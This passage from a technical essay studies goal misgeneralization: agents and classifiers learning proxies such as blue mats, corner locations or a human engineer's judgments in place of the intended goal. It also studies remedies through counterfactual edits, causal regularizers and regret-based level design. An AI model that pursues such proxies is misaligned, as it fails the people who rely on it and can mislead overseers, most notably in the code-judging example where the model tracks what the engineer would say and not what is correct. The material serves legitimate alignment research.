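The proposition measures error as the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the score of an ideal classifier that uses all the robust features and none of the spurious ones. Let *a* be the edited features' share of the robust total of 1. According to the proposition, incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

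That threshold is too high because one step of the proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which are correlated since both depend on the label. With that term restored, the error after incomplete edits is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)). The error without edits is 1/6, as Joshi and He found, so incomplete edits do harm only if *a* is below 1/2. Accuracy gives the same threshold, since it is Φ(√a) after incomplete edits and Φ(√½) without edits. Their qualitative point still holds, but in this model an edit covering 60% of the robust signal, for example, helps, whereas the published proposition implies that it hurts.

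The three-feature example falls outside the proposition because the squared averages of its two robust features add up to 2. A more general rule covers both the example and the proposition. If the spurious features become noise, incomplete edits reduce accuracy when the edited share of the robust signal is smaller than the robust share of the whole signal. In the example, the edit covers half the robust signal, and the robust features supply two thirds of the whole signal, so accuracy falls.

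Label-preserving edits have the opposite weakness, because the designer must know which feature is spurious but doesn't need to know which are robust. Suppose the designer subtracts 2y from the spurious feature and leaves the label and the robust features unchanged. With one robust and one spurious feature, the combined data have the same distribution as after label-changing edits, so they give the same weights. With two robust features, this edit leaves both intact and gives the 92% in the last column of the table.

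But label-preserving edits require the designer to know every spurious feature. With one robust and two spurious features, editing only one spurious feature this way leaves the other with as much weight as the robust one, and accuracy is 50% if both spurious features reverse. A label-changing edit to the robust feature removes the weight from both spurious features and gives 84% accuracy, without anyone having to identify them. So in this model, the better kind of edit depends on whether the designer can identify all the robust features or all the spurious ones.

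### What the linear model leaves out

Least squares does not favour features that are easy to use. If the spurious feature's values were 64 times larger, its weight would be 64 times smaller and the predictions would not change. Neural networks can favour such features, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows. It compares classifiers trained on data from a similar model, with two Gaussian features, to the statistically best classifier. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a network rely too much on the amplified feature, and deeper networks were more biased. With enough amplification, networks could rely more on the amplified feature even when it predicted the label less well than the other one. This is an *inductive bias*, a tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions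 over others that the data support equally well or better. The doses in the table may therefore be too low for a network whose proxy is easier to learn than the goal.

The argument that small doses are enough when nothing is noisy can also fail if the goal feature is more complicated. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a network with one hidden layer on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input alone helps predict it. A third input equals the label in most cases. They prove that if the exceptions are rare enough, the network learns the third input first and hardly learns the matching rule at all. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary cases and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the rule had the third input been uninformative.

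Their proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but keeps the shortcut, using separate groups of units for the two. So adding edited cases may leave the proxy in place alongside the goal, whereas in the linear model a full dose removes it.

The linear model also takes no actions. Its answer to one case does not affect which case comes next, but an agent that makes a wrong turn may end up in a part of the level it has rarely seen. The accuracies above therefore do not predict how often an agent will reach its goal.

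Perhaps the most important thing the linear model omits is exploration. In the model, a 25% dose means that a quarter of the evidence goes against the proxy. But an agent collects its own evidence, so changing a quarter of its levels may provide much less evidence against the proxy. If a CoinRun agent always jumps over a coin placed halfway through the level, it never receives the reward there and has no direct experience of what the coin is worth. The apples and shields game shows a milder version of the problem, since agents trained on short episodes did collect some evidence against the proxy. Shah and colleagues report that these agents' behaviour in the test fell between the two goals. They collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would, but more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes.

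## What the designer has to know about causes

The linear model assumes that someone knows which feature is robust and which is spurious, and can edit either one without changing the other. The designer of a real agent has to find out or assume which features are proxies, how they relate causally to the label or reward, how to change one without disturbing the rest, what the correct label, action or reward is after the change, and whether the edited case is possible.

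### A robot and its blue mats

Suppose a delivery robot is trained in a warehouse where every parcel lies on a blue mat, and it gets a reward for each parcel it picks up. The intended goal is to collect parcels, but the robot could instead learn a proxy, which is to go to blue mats. It would then drive past a parcel on bare concrete.

The designer first has to suspect that the robot is relying on the mats, when the parcels may also all be brown, close to a wall and under the same kind of lamp. Even then, the designer may vary the wrong property of the mats. If the robot looks for flat rectangles and the designer only varies the mats' colour, the robot can still use the same proxy in the new cases.

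The designer also needs to know why mats and parcels go together. The manager may place both according to one floor plan, so that the mats have no influence on the reward. Couriers may put parcels down wherever they find a mat. Moving a mat before they arrive would then move that day's parcels too, but moving it after they leave would not. Or a mat may mark parcels that have passed inspection, and the robot should leave all others alone. The mat is then part of the goal, and training the robot to ignore it would be a mistake. The delivery records could look the same in all three cases.

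Changing one thing at a time is difficult because objects in a room affect each other. A blue mat casts a faint blue tint on the parcel and raises it by a centimetre. If an image editor removes the mat but leaves the tint, the robot can still find parcels by looking for blue.

Somebody then has to work out what the robot should do in the edited case. Recolouring the mat leaves the recorded arm movements correct, but sliding the parcel two metres to the left makes them wrong. An agent that learns from reward avoids this problem only if the reward is right in the new case. If scales in the mats register pick-ups, the robot earns no reward for picking up a parcel from the floor, and the extra training teaches it to keep going to the mats. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

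The edited case also has to be physically possible, and the robot has to be able to complete the task. If an edit removes the mat but leaves the parcel hanging in the air above where it was, the robot could learn to grip at the wrong height. If an edit puts the parcel behind a locked door, the robot gets no reward whatever it does, so the case cannot teach it to prefer one goal over the other.

### Editing the picture instead of the world

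*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* gives a precise condition for when editing an image is as good as changing the scene. It considers data from several *domains*, which are settings such as different warehouses or landscapes, and assumes this causal graph:

```
hidden cause → domain → domain features → image
hidden cause → target → target features → image
```

The target is what the classifier should predict. In the paper's example, the target is the animal in a photograph, the domain is the landscape, and the hidden cause is the country. Switzerland has more cows than camels and more pasture than desert, so the landscape predicts the animal without influencing it. The surest way to remove this correlation would be to take a cow to the desert and photograph it there. Editing existing photographs can simulate that intervention if it changes only features that the domain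 causes and the target does not.

Let h_d be the domain features, h_y the target features, and *f* the process that turns them into an image. The paper calls its condition *intervention-augmentation equivariance*. For every random edit, there must be some random change to the domain features such that

- edit(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

On the left, someone takes the picture and then edits it, while on the right, someone changes the scene and then takes the picture. For the robot, recolouring the mat in an image has to give the picture the camera would have taken if someone had swapped the mat. The leftover tint violates this condition, and so does shifting the colours of the whole image if the robot needs coloured stickers to recognize fragile parcels.

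The condition is stricter than keeping the label correct. An upside-down photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but dogs are usually upright, so posture is a feature that the target causes. In experiments, random rotations alone sharply reduced accuracy on a dataset of animals, people and objects.

They also propose a procedure for choosing among transformations, starting from a list of ten, such as rotation, flipping and changes of hue:

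1. Divide the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each transformation, train a classifier to guess which domain an image came from, applying the transformation to the training images. Measure its accuracy on the validation images.
3. Choose the transformation that gives the lowest accuracy, averaged over five random seeds, and any others that are statistically indistinguishable from it.

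A transformation that makes the domain hard to guess has presumably disrupted the domain features. The researchers tested the procedure on handwritten digits at different angles, on coloured digits for which the link between colour and label in training was mostly reversed in the test, and on pictures in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). The table gives accuracy in domains left out of training.

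| Dataset | No augmentation | Selected transformations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| Pictures in four styles | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

Choosing well matters, since applying every transformation was worse than applying none on two of the three datasets. But the procedure may not reliably choose well. The choice was easy for the rotated digits because rotation cut the domain classifier's accuracy to 65%, while no other transformation brought it below 88%. For the coloured digits, accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.5% with every transformation. The procedure correctly selected hue, but it also selected sideways shifts, which have nothing to do with colour. The gap in accuracy between these two and rotation, which it did not select, was about 0.002 percentage points.

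The reason is that the two training domains had almost the same relation between colour and label. Given how often the researchers flipped labels and colours, even the best possible classifier could have identified the domain correctly only 52.5% of the time. The robot's designer would be worse off, because if the mats are blue in every training warehouse, their colour does not distinguish one warehouse from another, and nothing would lead the procedure to select recolouring. The procedure can detect a proxy only if the proxy varies between domains, and it can choose only from transformations that someone has already listed.

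According to the paper, designers of real applications usually can't check whether an augmentation has covered all the domain features or has altered some target features by mistake. Partial coverage can still help. In a simulation with five domain features and five target features, adding noise to at least three of the domain features gave lower test error than training without augmentation.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. They study a linear model in which a hidden common cause distorts the apparent effect of the inputs on an outcome. They prove that if an augmentation leaves the true outcome unchanged, training with it estimates the effect at least as well as ordinary training does. The estimate improves only if the augmentation changes some of the spurious features,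 which they say may take domain knowledge to arrange. They advise using such augmentations generously.

The two papers measure different things, which is why this seems to conflict with the harm from rotating pictures. Akbar and colleagues measure how well a model captures the effect of the input on the outcome. Turning a dog upside down does not affect its species, so by that measure a model loses nothing by ignoring posture. But species affects posture, so posture is useful to a classifier. A designer therefore has to know whether a feature affects the label or the label affects the feature.

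### When the label causes the features

Veitch and colleagues work out what follows from the direction of the arrow. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, such as the colour of the mat, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been *z* and nothing else had changed. A predictor *f* has *counterfactual invariance* to Z if, for all values *z* and *z′*,

- f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

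Ordinary data never contain both versions of the same case, so a predictor's invariance cannot be checked directly. The researchers derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, and add a *regularizer*, a penalty during training for departing from those patterns. The *marginal* regularizer penalizes any difference between the predictions for different values of Z. The *conditional* regularizer penalizes such differences only among cases with the same label.

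When the label causes the features, the conditional regularizer is the right one. Suppose a detector reports whether a photograph of a patch of floor shows a parcel. The parcel causes the pixels. Suppose also that in one warehouse, 90 of 100 patches with a parcel have a blue mat, and so do 10 of 100 patches without one. A perfect detector that ignores mats will report a parcel on 90% of the blue patches and 10% of the others. The marginal regularizer would penalize this difference, even though the detector makes no mistakes. The conditional regularizer would not, because the detector reports a parcel on every patch that has one and on no patch that doesn't, whatever the mat.

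The reverse case is predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful. Here the text causes the label, and the review's sentiment should not matter. Suppose people who review books are more upbeat than other reviewers, and book buyers are more likely than other buyers to vote a review helpful. A predictor that uses only the quality of the writing gives upbeat and gloomy reviews similar scores overall, so the marginal regularizer does not penalize it.

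Among reviews with many votes, however, a gloomy one is less likely to be about a book and more likely to have earned its votes by being well written. The predictor will therefore score the gloomy reviews in this group higher, and the conditional regularizer would penalize it for a difference it didn't cause. If the link between sentiment and votes instead came from how the reviews were selected for the dataset, the conditional regularizer could be right again. So the designer may need to know how the data were collected as well as what causes what.

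Choosing the wrong regularizer gave worse results in the researchers' experiments with BERT. In one, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that their spelling carried a spurious signal about the rating. After training with the conditional regularizer, which was correct here, reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predictions. The lowest rate with the marginal regularizer was 2.8%, and that model was much less accurate. In another experiment, on predicting a product's category, the marginal regularizer made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was with no regularizer.

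Neither regularizer would help in the original warehouse if every blue mat also had a parcel on it. The conditional one would have no parcels off the mats to compare with those on them. The marginal one would push the detector towards giving the same answers for patches with and without parcels. Edited cases could supply the missing examples.

### Independence without invariance

Even the correct regularizer does not guarantee invariance, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how far from invariant a detector that satisfies it can be. Suppose that half the parcels are boxes and half are bags, and that both kinds are equally common on blue and grey mats. A detector that finds boxes only on blue mats and bags only on grey ones will find half the parcels on each colour. So will a detector that misses every second parcel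 regardless of the mat. The conditional regularizer gives both the same penalty, although swapping the mat would reverse the first detector's answer for every parcel and never change the second's.

Fawkes and Evans prove the general result that, for a predictor with two possible answers, no set of statistical independences limits how often changing Z would change the answer. The regularizers can still be useful. Training also favours accuracy, which would count against both of these detectors, and the correct regularizer reduced sensitivity in the BERT experiments. But a designer who sees no correlation between the mats and the robot's errors cannot conclude that the robot ignores the mats.

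They also prove that when all variables are discrete, an exactly invariant predictor can almost always use only inputs that Z does not influence. The exceptions are cases where the influence can be undone. For example, if Z adds 2 to a reading of 0 or 1, whether the result is odd or even still reveals the original. If every input depends on Z irreversibly, only a predictor that always gives the same answer is exactly invariant. Approximate invariance may be enough in practice, so a blue tint on every pixel might not rule out a useful predictor, but the designer still has to know how far the mat's influence extends.

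Edited pairs avoid the problem with independences, because the designer can change the mat in a single image and see whether the answer changes. But the edit has to be right, and there may be more than one right edit. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* gives the example of a group of reviewers, 90% of them straightforward and 10% sarcastic. A straightforward reviewer who likes a product writes in a positive tone, but so does a sarcastic one who dislikes it. An editor asked to rewrite a positive review as if the reviewer had felt the opposite will probably assume the reviewer was sincere and make the tone negative. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the correct rewrite has a neutral tone. An editor who always assumes sincerity will never produce that version, so the edited pairs don't constrain how the classifier treats neutral reviews.

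This applies to human annotators as well as to models. The paper's remedy is to make an edit for every likely background condition, for instance by suggesting several to the annotator. Someone therefore has to know which conditions are likely.

### Whether more data would be enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a lemma showing that, in one important case, no amount of training data makes all this knowledge unnecessary. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if, in every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. For example, an environment is ambiguous between collecting parcels and going to blue mats if each mat has one parcel on it and the task involves only reaching the parcel.

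The lemma also requires that the goals *substantially diverge*, which means that in some other situation every policy that is best for the proxy is very bad for the intended goal. If a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may then produce one that pursues the proxy elsewhere. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that pursues the proxy optimally in every possible situation.
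2. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal in every training situation.
3. The training method may therefore produce it.
4. In the situation where the goals diverge, the agent is still highly capable but does very badly at the intended goal.

This argument does not depend on the number of training cases. Akbar and colleagues similarly stress that distortion from a hidden common cause is not a problem of sample size, and they prove their main results for unlimited data.

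The lemma shows only that misgeneralization is possible, not how likely it is. It assumes that the training method does not favour some agents over others when all are optimal in training, but real methods do. A designer who knew that training favoured parcels over mats could rely on that. But the designer would have to know this as well, and the experiments with coloured shapes show how hard such biases are to predict.

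More varied data can help even if nobody has thought about mats. If the robot also trains in warehouses where some parcels lie on the floor, and the reward is correct there, the ambiguity disappears. So the claim about data is partly right, if it is about variety rather than quantity. Removing the ambiguity still may not be enough, because training can stop short of the optimum when the cases that distinguish the goals are rare.

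In some tasks, nobody can supply training cases that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. These predictions differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer cannot provide the correct labels needed to distinguish the two goals. The designer knows the proxy, and can perhaps even write suitable code, but does not know the right answer. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes in training, the incorrect labels fit the wrong goal better than the intended one.

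### What search, simulators and language models can supply

Software can supply some of this knowledge. Adversarial search can look for distinguishing levels even if the designer hasn't identified the proxy. A simulator can compute a parcel's tint and height after its mat is removed, and can reject a parcel that hangs in the air. But the simulator varies only what its programmers have made variable, and its reward function is only as good as their understanding of the task.

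Language models can suggest which features matter and how they are related. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of a robot's state are relevant to an instruction, then trains the robot's reward model to ignore the rest. Given the instruction "collect the parcels", a language model would probably mark the colour of the mats as irrelevant unless someone had told it what the mats mean. That would be a mistake in the warehouse where a mat means that a parcel has passed inspection.

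Tests of causal knowledge in language models give mixed results. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 extracted causal graphs from written descriptions with an F1 score above 85 when the descriptions were clean. F1 combines the share of true arrows the model found with the share of its arrows that were true, and has a maximum of 100. Its scores varied with the wording of the prompt and fell as noise increased. Reading a graph off a description is easier than knowing how a warehouse works without a description.

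For that, a model has to draw on what it learned in training, which *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) calls an "attractive, yet imperfect" source. Models can invent plausible links, and a correct answer may be memorized, since many benchmark graphs are public. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) ran a small check for memorization by asking gpt-5-nano, a small model, to recite well-known graphs by name. The model reproduced one almost perfectly. For another, only two of its 15 arrows were right, and for a third, none were. A high score on the first graph would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would do in a new warehouse.

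GPT-4 and gpt-5-nano are much weaker than the best current models, which probably make fewer errors. Some disagreements may remain even with better models, because a causal graph partly reflects choices about how finely to divide the world. For this reason, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which scores language models against expert-drawn graphs, warns that some arrows it counts as mistakes may be valid.

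A person still has to decide what the agent is for. Whether the robot should collect a parcel from the bare floor depends on what its owner wants, and causal knowledge about warehouses will not settle that if the owner has not made it clear. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that leaves this decision to the user. In its example, a household robot fails to fetch a glass mug because it has only seen ceramic and metal ones. The user demonstrates the task once. The system then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the user did, such as turning the glass into ceramic, and asks the user whether that feature should matter. If the user says no, the system copies the demonstration with many different materials and trains the robot on the copies. A user who considers the glass object a cup rather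 than a mug would say yes.

People needed the system's help to find the feature. In a pilot study, none of the five users did better than chance at picking out the relevant features unaided. In the main study, seeing the robot succeed in the altered scene made the 20 participants significantly better at identifying the cause of the failure. The search required the researchers to supply a list of features that might vary and a tool for editing each one, so it could not have found a proxy missing from the list.

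The participants also made mistakes in the part that only people can do. When the feature mattered to the task, they recognized this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, their answers could have led the system to train the robot to ignore something it needed. The decision may have been easier in the study than it would be at home, because Peng and colleagues told the participants what they were supposed to want.

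## Changing training environments so that goal and proxy come apart

Some of these difficulties don't arise in games, where the software can put a coin anywhere and still reward the agent correctly. The most direct evidence for the remedy therefore comes from games, in which researchers have changed the training levels, trained new agents on them and observed which goal the agents pursued.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

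Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They then counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin but still reached the end of the level. This happened far less often when just 2% of the training levels had random coins than when none did, and larger shares reduced it further. The paper's default is 100,000 training levels, so 2% would be about 2,000.

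The agents could already get through levels, so the improvement probably reflects a change in what they pursued rather than in how well they played. Langosco and colleagues did not test any percentages between 0% and 2%, so their results don't show how little would have been enough.

Langosco and colleagues got less encouraging results from their maze experiment. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the reward was.

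This is less surprising given how little reward the proxy loses. If the region has 25 open squares, the cheese is in the corner in only one maze out of 25. But a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around will find the cheese almost as quickly as one that heads straight for it. Training on such mazes discourages "go to the corner" but not "go to the upper right", which fails just as badly when the cheese is at the bottom left. The effect of the changed levels depends on how much reward the proxy loses in them, as well as on how many there are.

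### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues build both quantities into their definitions. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level never gives the agent a reason to drop the proxy. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return by more than C. (The return is the total reward from one episode, with later rewards counting slightly less.)

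The words "at least one" make the definition broad enough to include mazes in which the cheese blocks the only route to the corner. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so no policy can reach the corner in these mazes, and all policies do equally well on the proxy, including one that stands still.

The theorems use three more quantities:

- α is the share of C-distinguishing levels in training
- β is their share in deployment, when the agent is in use
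- ε is the tolerance, or how far from the best result training may stop.

All other levels are non-distinguishing. Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, and assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy is good enough for training to stop at, yet pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible return there. The proof constructs one:

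1. In every level, let the policy do something that is optimal for the proxy. In distinguishing levels, choose an option that loses more than C.
2. In non-distinguishing levels, this policy loses nothing.
3. In distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.
4. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

Theorem 2 replaces the average return with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to reduce its regret on them. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best for any mix of levels in deployment. This holds because an agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every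 level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

In the earlier example, the cheese was away from the corner in just one of the 100 training mazes. Suppose it is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes and the tolerance is 0.02.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Worst-case regret |
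|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

Ordinary training could end with either policy, but training against the adversary could not end with the corner policy, because its regret of 1 is far above the tolerance.

But the comparison is somewhat unequal. The adversary may choose any level, while ordinary training has to use a fixed mix. A regret of 0.02 in the worst level is also much harder to achieve than an average return within 0.02 of the best. Under the second theorem, the difficulty is therefore in finding the right levels and training well on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the adversary's levels fall short of the maximum regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. If the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner, η is 1 for the corner policy, and the guarantee no longer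 rules that policy out.

The guarantee is also weaker for an agent that sees only part of a level. If a maze has two closed boxes, one containing cheese, and the mouse may open only one, every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.5 for one of the two arrangements. A mouse that ignores visible cheese half the time in other mazes has a regret of 0.5 there, so its worst-case regret may be no higher than that of a mouse that always takes visible cheese. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe how training stagnates as a result, because once the agent's regret is down to this bound everywhere, the adversary picks only levels where regret cannot fall further. They propose a refined objective to address this.

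An adversary that selects mazes only for low returns does not work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried one, and for most training mixes it filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy can do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by selecting it.

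### How many levels random sampling needs

*Domain randomization* means training on levels sampled at random from a fixed, varied distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained some agents with no such levels and others with only such levels.

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with domain randomization |
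|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents tended to pursue the proxy, even though the number of distinguishing levels was not especially small. The published settings imply about 1.6 million levels in a run of the corner game, if each of the 256 parallel games got one new level per round. A 1% share would then have supplied about 16,000 distinguishing levels, which was not enough to prevent the agents from learning the proxy.

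CoinRun may have needed fewer because an agent running to the right often touches a misplaced coin by accident and receives the reward, whereas a mouse heading for a corner rarely comes across the cheese. Neither study tested this explanation.

The required share also depends on how prominent the proxy is. The mouse's observation is a stack of grids, and in the main experiments the dish appeared in six of them and the cheese in only one. When the dish also appeared in only one, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares. The extra copies of the dish made misgeneralization much more likely, although they added no information. This fits the tendency of classifiers to rely too much on amplified features, so a percentage that works in one game may fail in another with the same rules and rewards.

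More training only partly made up for a shortage of distinguishing levels. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower percentages, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization reduced misgeneralization less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

### Searching for levels with high regret

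Regret-based methods try to find the useful levels automatically. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, developed a method called robust prioritized level replay, which alternates at random between searching and training:

1. In a search round, the software generates new levels and the agent plays them without learning from them.
2. The algorithm estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
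3. In a training round, the agent plays levels from the store and learns from them.
4. The algorithm updates the estimates for those levels, so levels the agent has mastered gradually drop out.

The algorithm prefers stored levels with high estimated regret, but it also returns to levels it has not checked for a while, since the agent may have changed. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) writes the probability of choosing a level as

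- P(level) = (1 − ρ) · P_regret(level) + ρ · P_age(level)

where P_regret favours high estimates and P_age favours old ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 and kept 4,096 levels in the store.

Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for playing random levels without learning from them. Let *p* be the share of training on levels that maximize regret, with the rest on random levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can improve by changing only its own strategy, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − *p*) of the lowest possible. This guarantees nothing at *p* = 0.5, but skipping learning on random levels makes *p* = 1, which removes the gap. Training may never reach an equilibrium, but the version that skipped learning on random levels also generalized better in their experiments.

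Suppose that a mouse always goes to the corner and that one new maze in 1,000 has the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret is close to 1 in those mazes and close to 0 in the ordinary mazes it can solve. The rare mazes therefore accumulate in the store without anyone having to identify the corner as the proxy, and the mouse trains on them far more often than once in 1,000 levels.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds a further step. After the agent trains on a stored level, the software makes a few random changes to that level, lets the agent play the result without learning, and stores it if the estimated regret is high. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so one useful level can lead to many more. Parker-Holder and colleagues designed it to make agents more capable. In mazes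 designed by people, its agents had a nearly perfect success rate, compared with less than 80% for the next best method.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that both methods can improve goals as well. In the corner game, both avoided misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomization needed about 10%. With exact regret values, ACCEL was highly robust in all three games at every share above zero. At a share of one in 100,000, a run of the corner game would have generated only about 16 new distinguishing levels. ACCEL could then produce many variants of these through its edits, which moved walls and the mouse but never the cheese.

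When the share is zero, such edits have no distinguishing levels to start from. The researchers therefore tested a variant in which each edit also moved the cheese to a random position. (In the keys and chests game, the edit instead chose at random whether keys or chests would be scarce.) This variant filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the level generator never produced any, and it showed that ACCEL can prevent misgeneralization in that case. But a designer has to write the edit that moves the cheese, and could then simply apply it to a tenth of the training levels. The success with one level in 100,000 is therefore better evidence that searching for high-regret levels helps.

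Finding the useful levels is also harder in larger environments. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, consider mazes with a key and a locked door. The agent can ignore both in most random mazes and needs the key only in the few where the door blocks the way. Methods that choose among randomly generated levels worked in small versions of such environments but failed in larger ones. Mead and colleagues instead train a generator that builds each part of the level as the agent comes to see it.

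The search also depends on the reward being correct. If the delivery robot's reward came only from scales in the mats, its measured regret for parcels on the bare floor would be zero, and the search would skip the cases that distinguish parcels from mats.

### Estimating regret

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate this for the cheese mazes by finding the shortest path. For the keys and chests game, their program compared 21,600 orders of collecting the objects. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so they also tested an estimate that subtracts the agent's latest average return in a level from its highest return there.

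In the keys and chests game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. An example with invented numbers, which ignores the discount for later rewards, shows how this can happen. The agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, because each chest uses up a key.

| Level | Best possible | Agent's best so far | Latest average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
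| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first level, the agent wastes time on surplus keys and has never opened more than one chest. The estimate uses one chest as the best possible result, so the algorithm prioritizes the second level, which does little to correct the agent's goal. A single accidental visit to the cheese reveals most of the regret in the cheese mazes, but a high return in the keys and chests game takes several correct steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance when chests are scarce. They suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility was a disadvantage here because it took the search further in the wrong direction.

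This problem is especially serious for goal misgeneralization, because the more consistently an agent pursues a proxy, the less likely it is ever to receive the return from which it could learn what it is missing.

Other estimates of regret also have drawbacks. One trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns, which is zero if both learn the same proxy. Another trains a new agent to solve each level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as computationally intensive when learning a task takes many steps. Positive value loss, a common estimate, measures how much better an episode goes than the agent's critic predicted. As Mead and colleagues observe, this seems a poor match for regret, since a difficult level usually goes worse than predicted.

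Mead and colleagues' own estimate gives a high score to levels where the critic predicts a high return at some point but the agent then gets much less. This might suit goal misgeneralization well, because the CoinRun critic's estimates were highest near the end wall. An agent that ran past the coin to the wall would get much less than predicted. The critic can also overestimate what is possible in an unsolvable level, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. An agent that always ignores the coin never solves a level where the coin is off its route, so this rule could discard the levels that would correct its goal. Mead and colleagues evaluated the estimate on capability, and its effect on goals has not been tested.

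The problem is not close to a general solution. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimating regret "a fundamental challenge". It warns that a level generator may focus on tasks where the agent does badly because of randomness, or overlook informative tasks.

### Whether random levels are counterfactuals

Most of the levels in these experiments are not strict counterfactuals, because a new CoinRun level with a randomly placed coin also has different platforms and enemies. The designer changes the rule for placing coins instead of moving the coin in an existing level. This is enough to break the correlation between the coin and the wall if there are many levels.

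True counterfactuals could have an advantage over new random levels when there are only a few levels. Suppose a designer adds 20 new levels with randomly placed coins, and by chance most of them have few enemies. An agent could learn to look for the coin when there are few enemies and to run right otherwise. If the designer instead takes 20 existing levels and adds a copy of each with only the coin moved, both versions have the same number of enemies, so the agent can't use that number to predict where the coin is.

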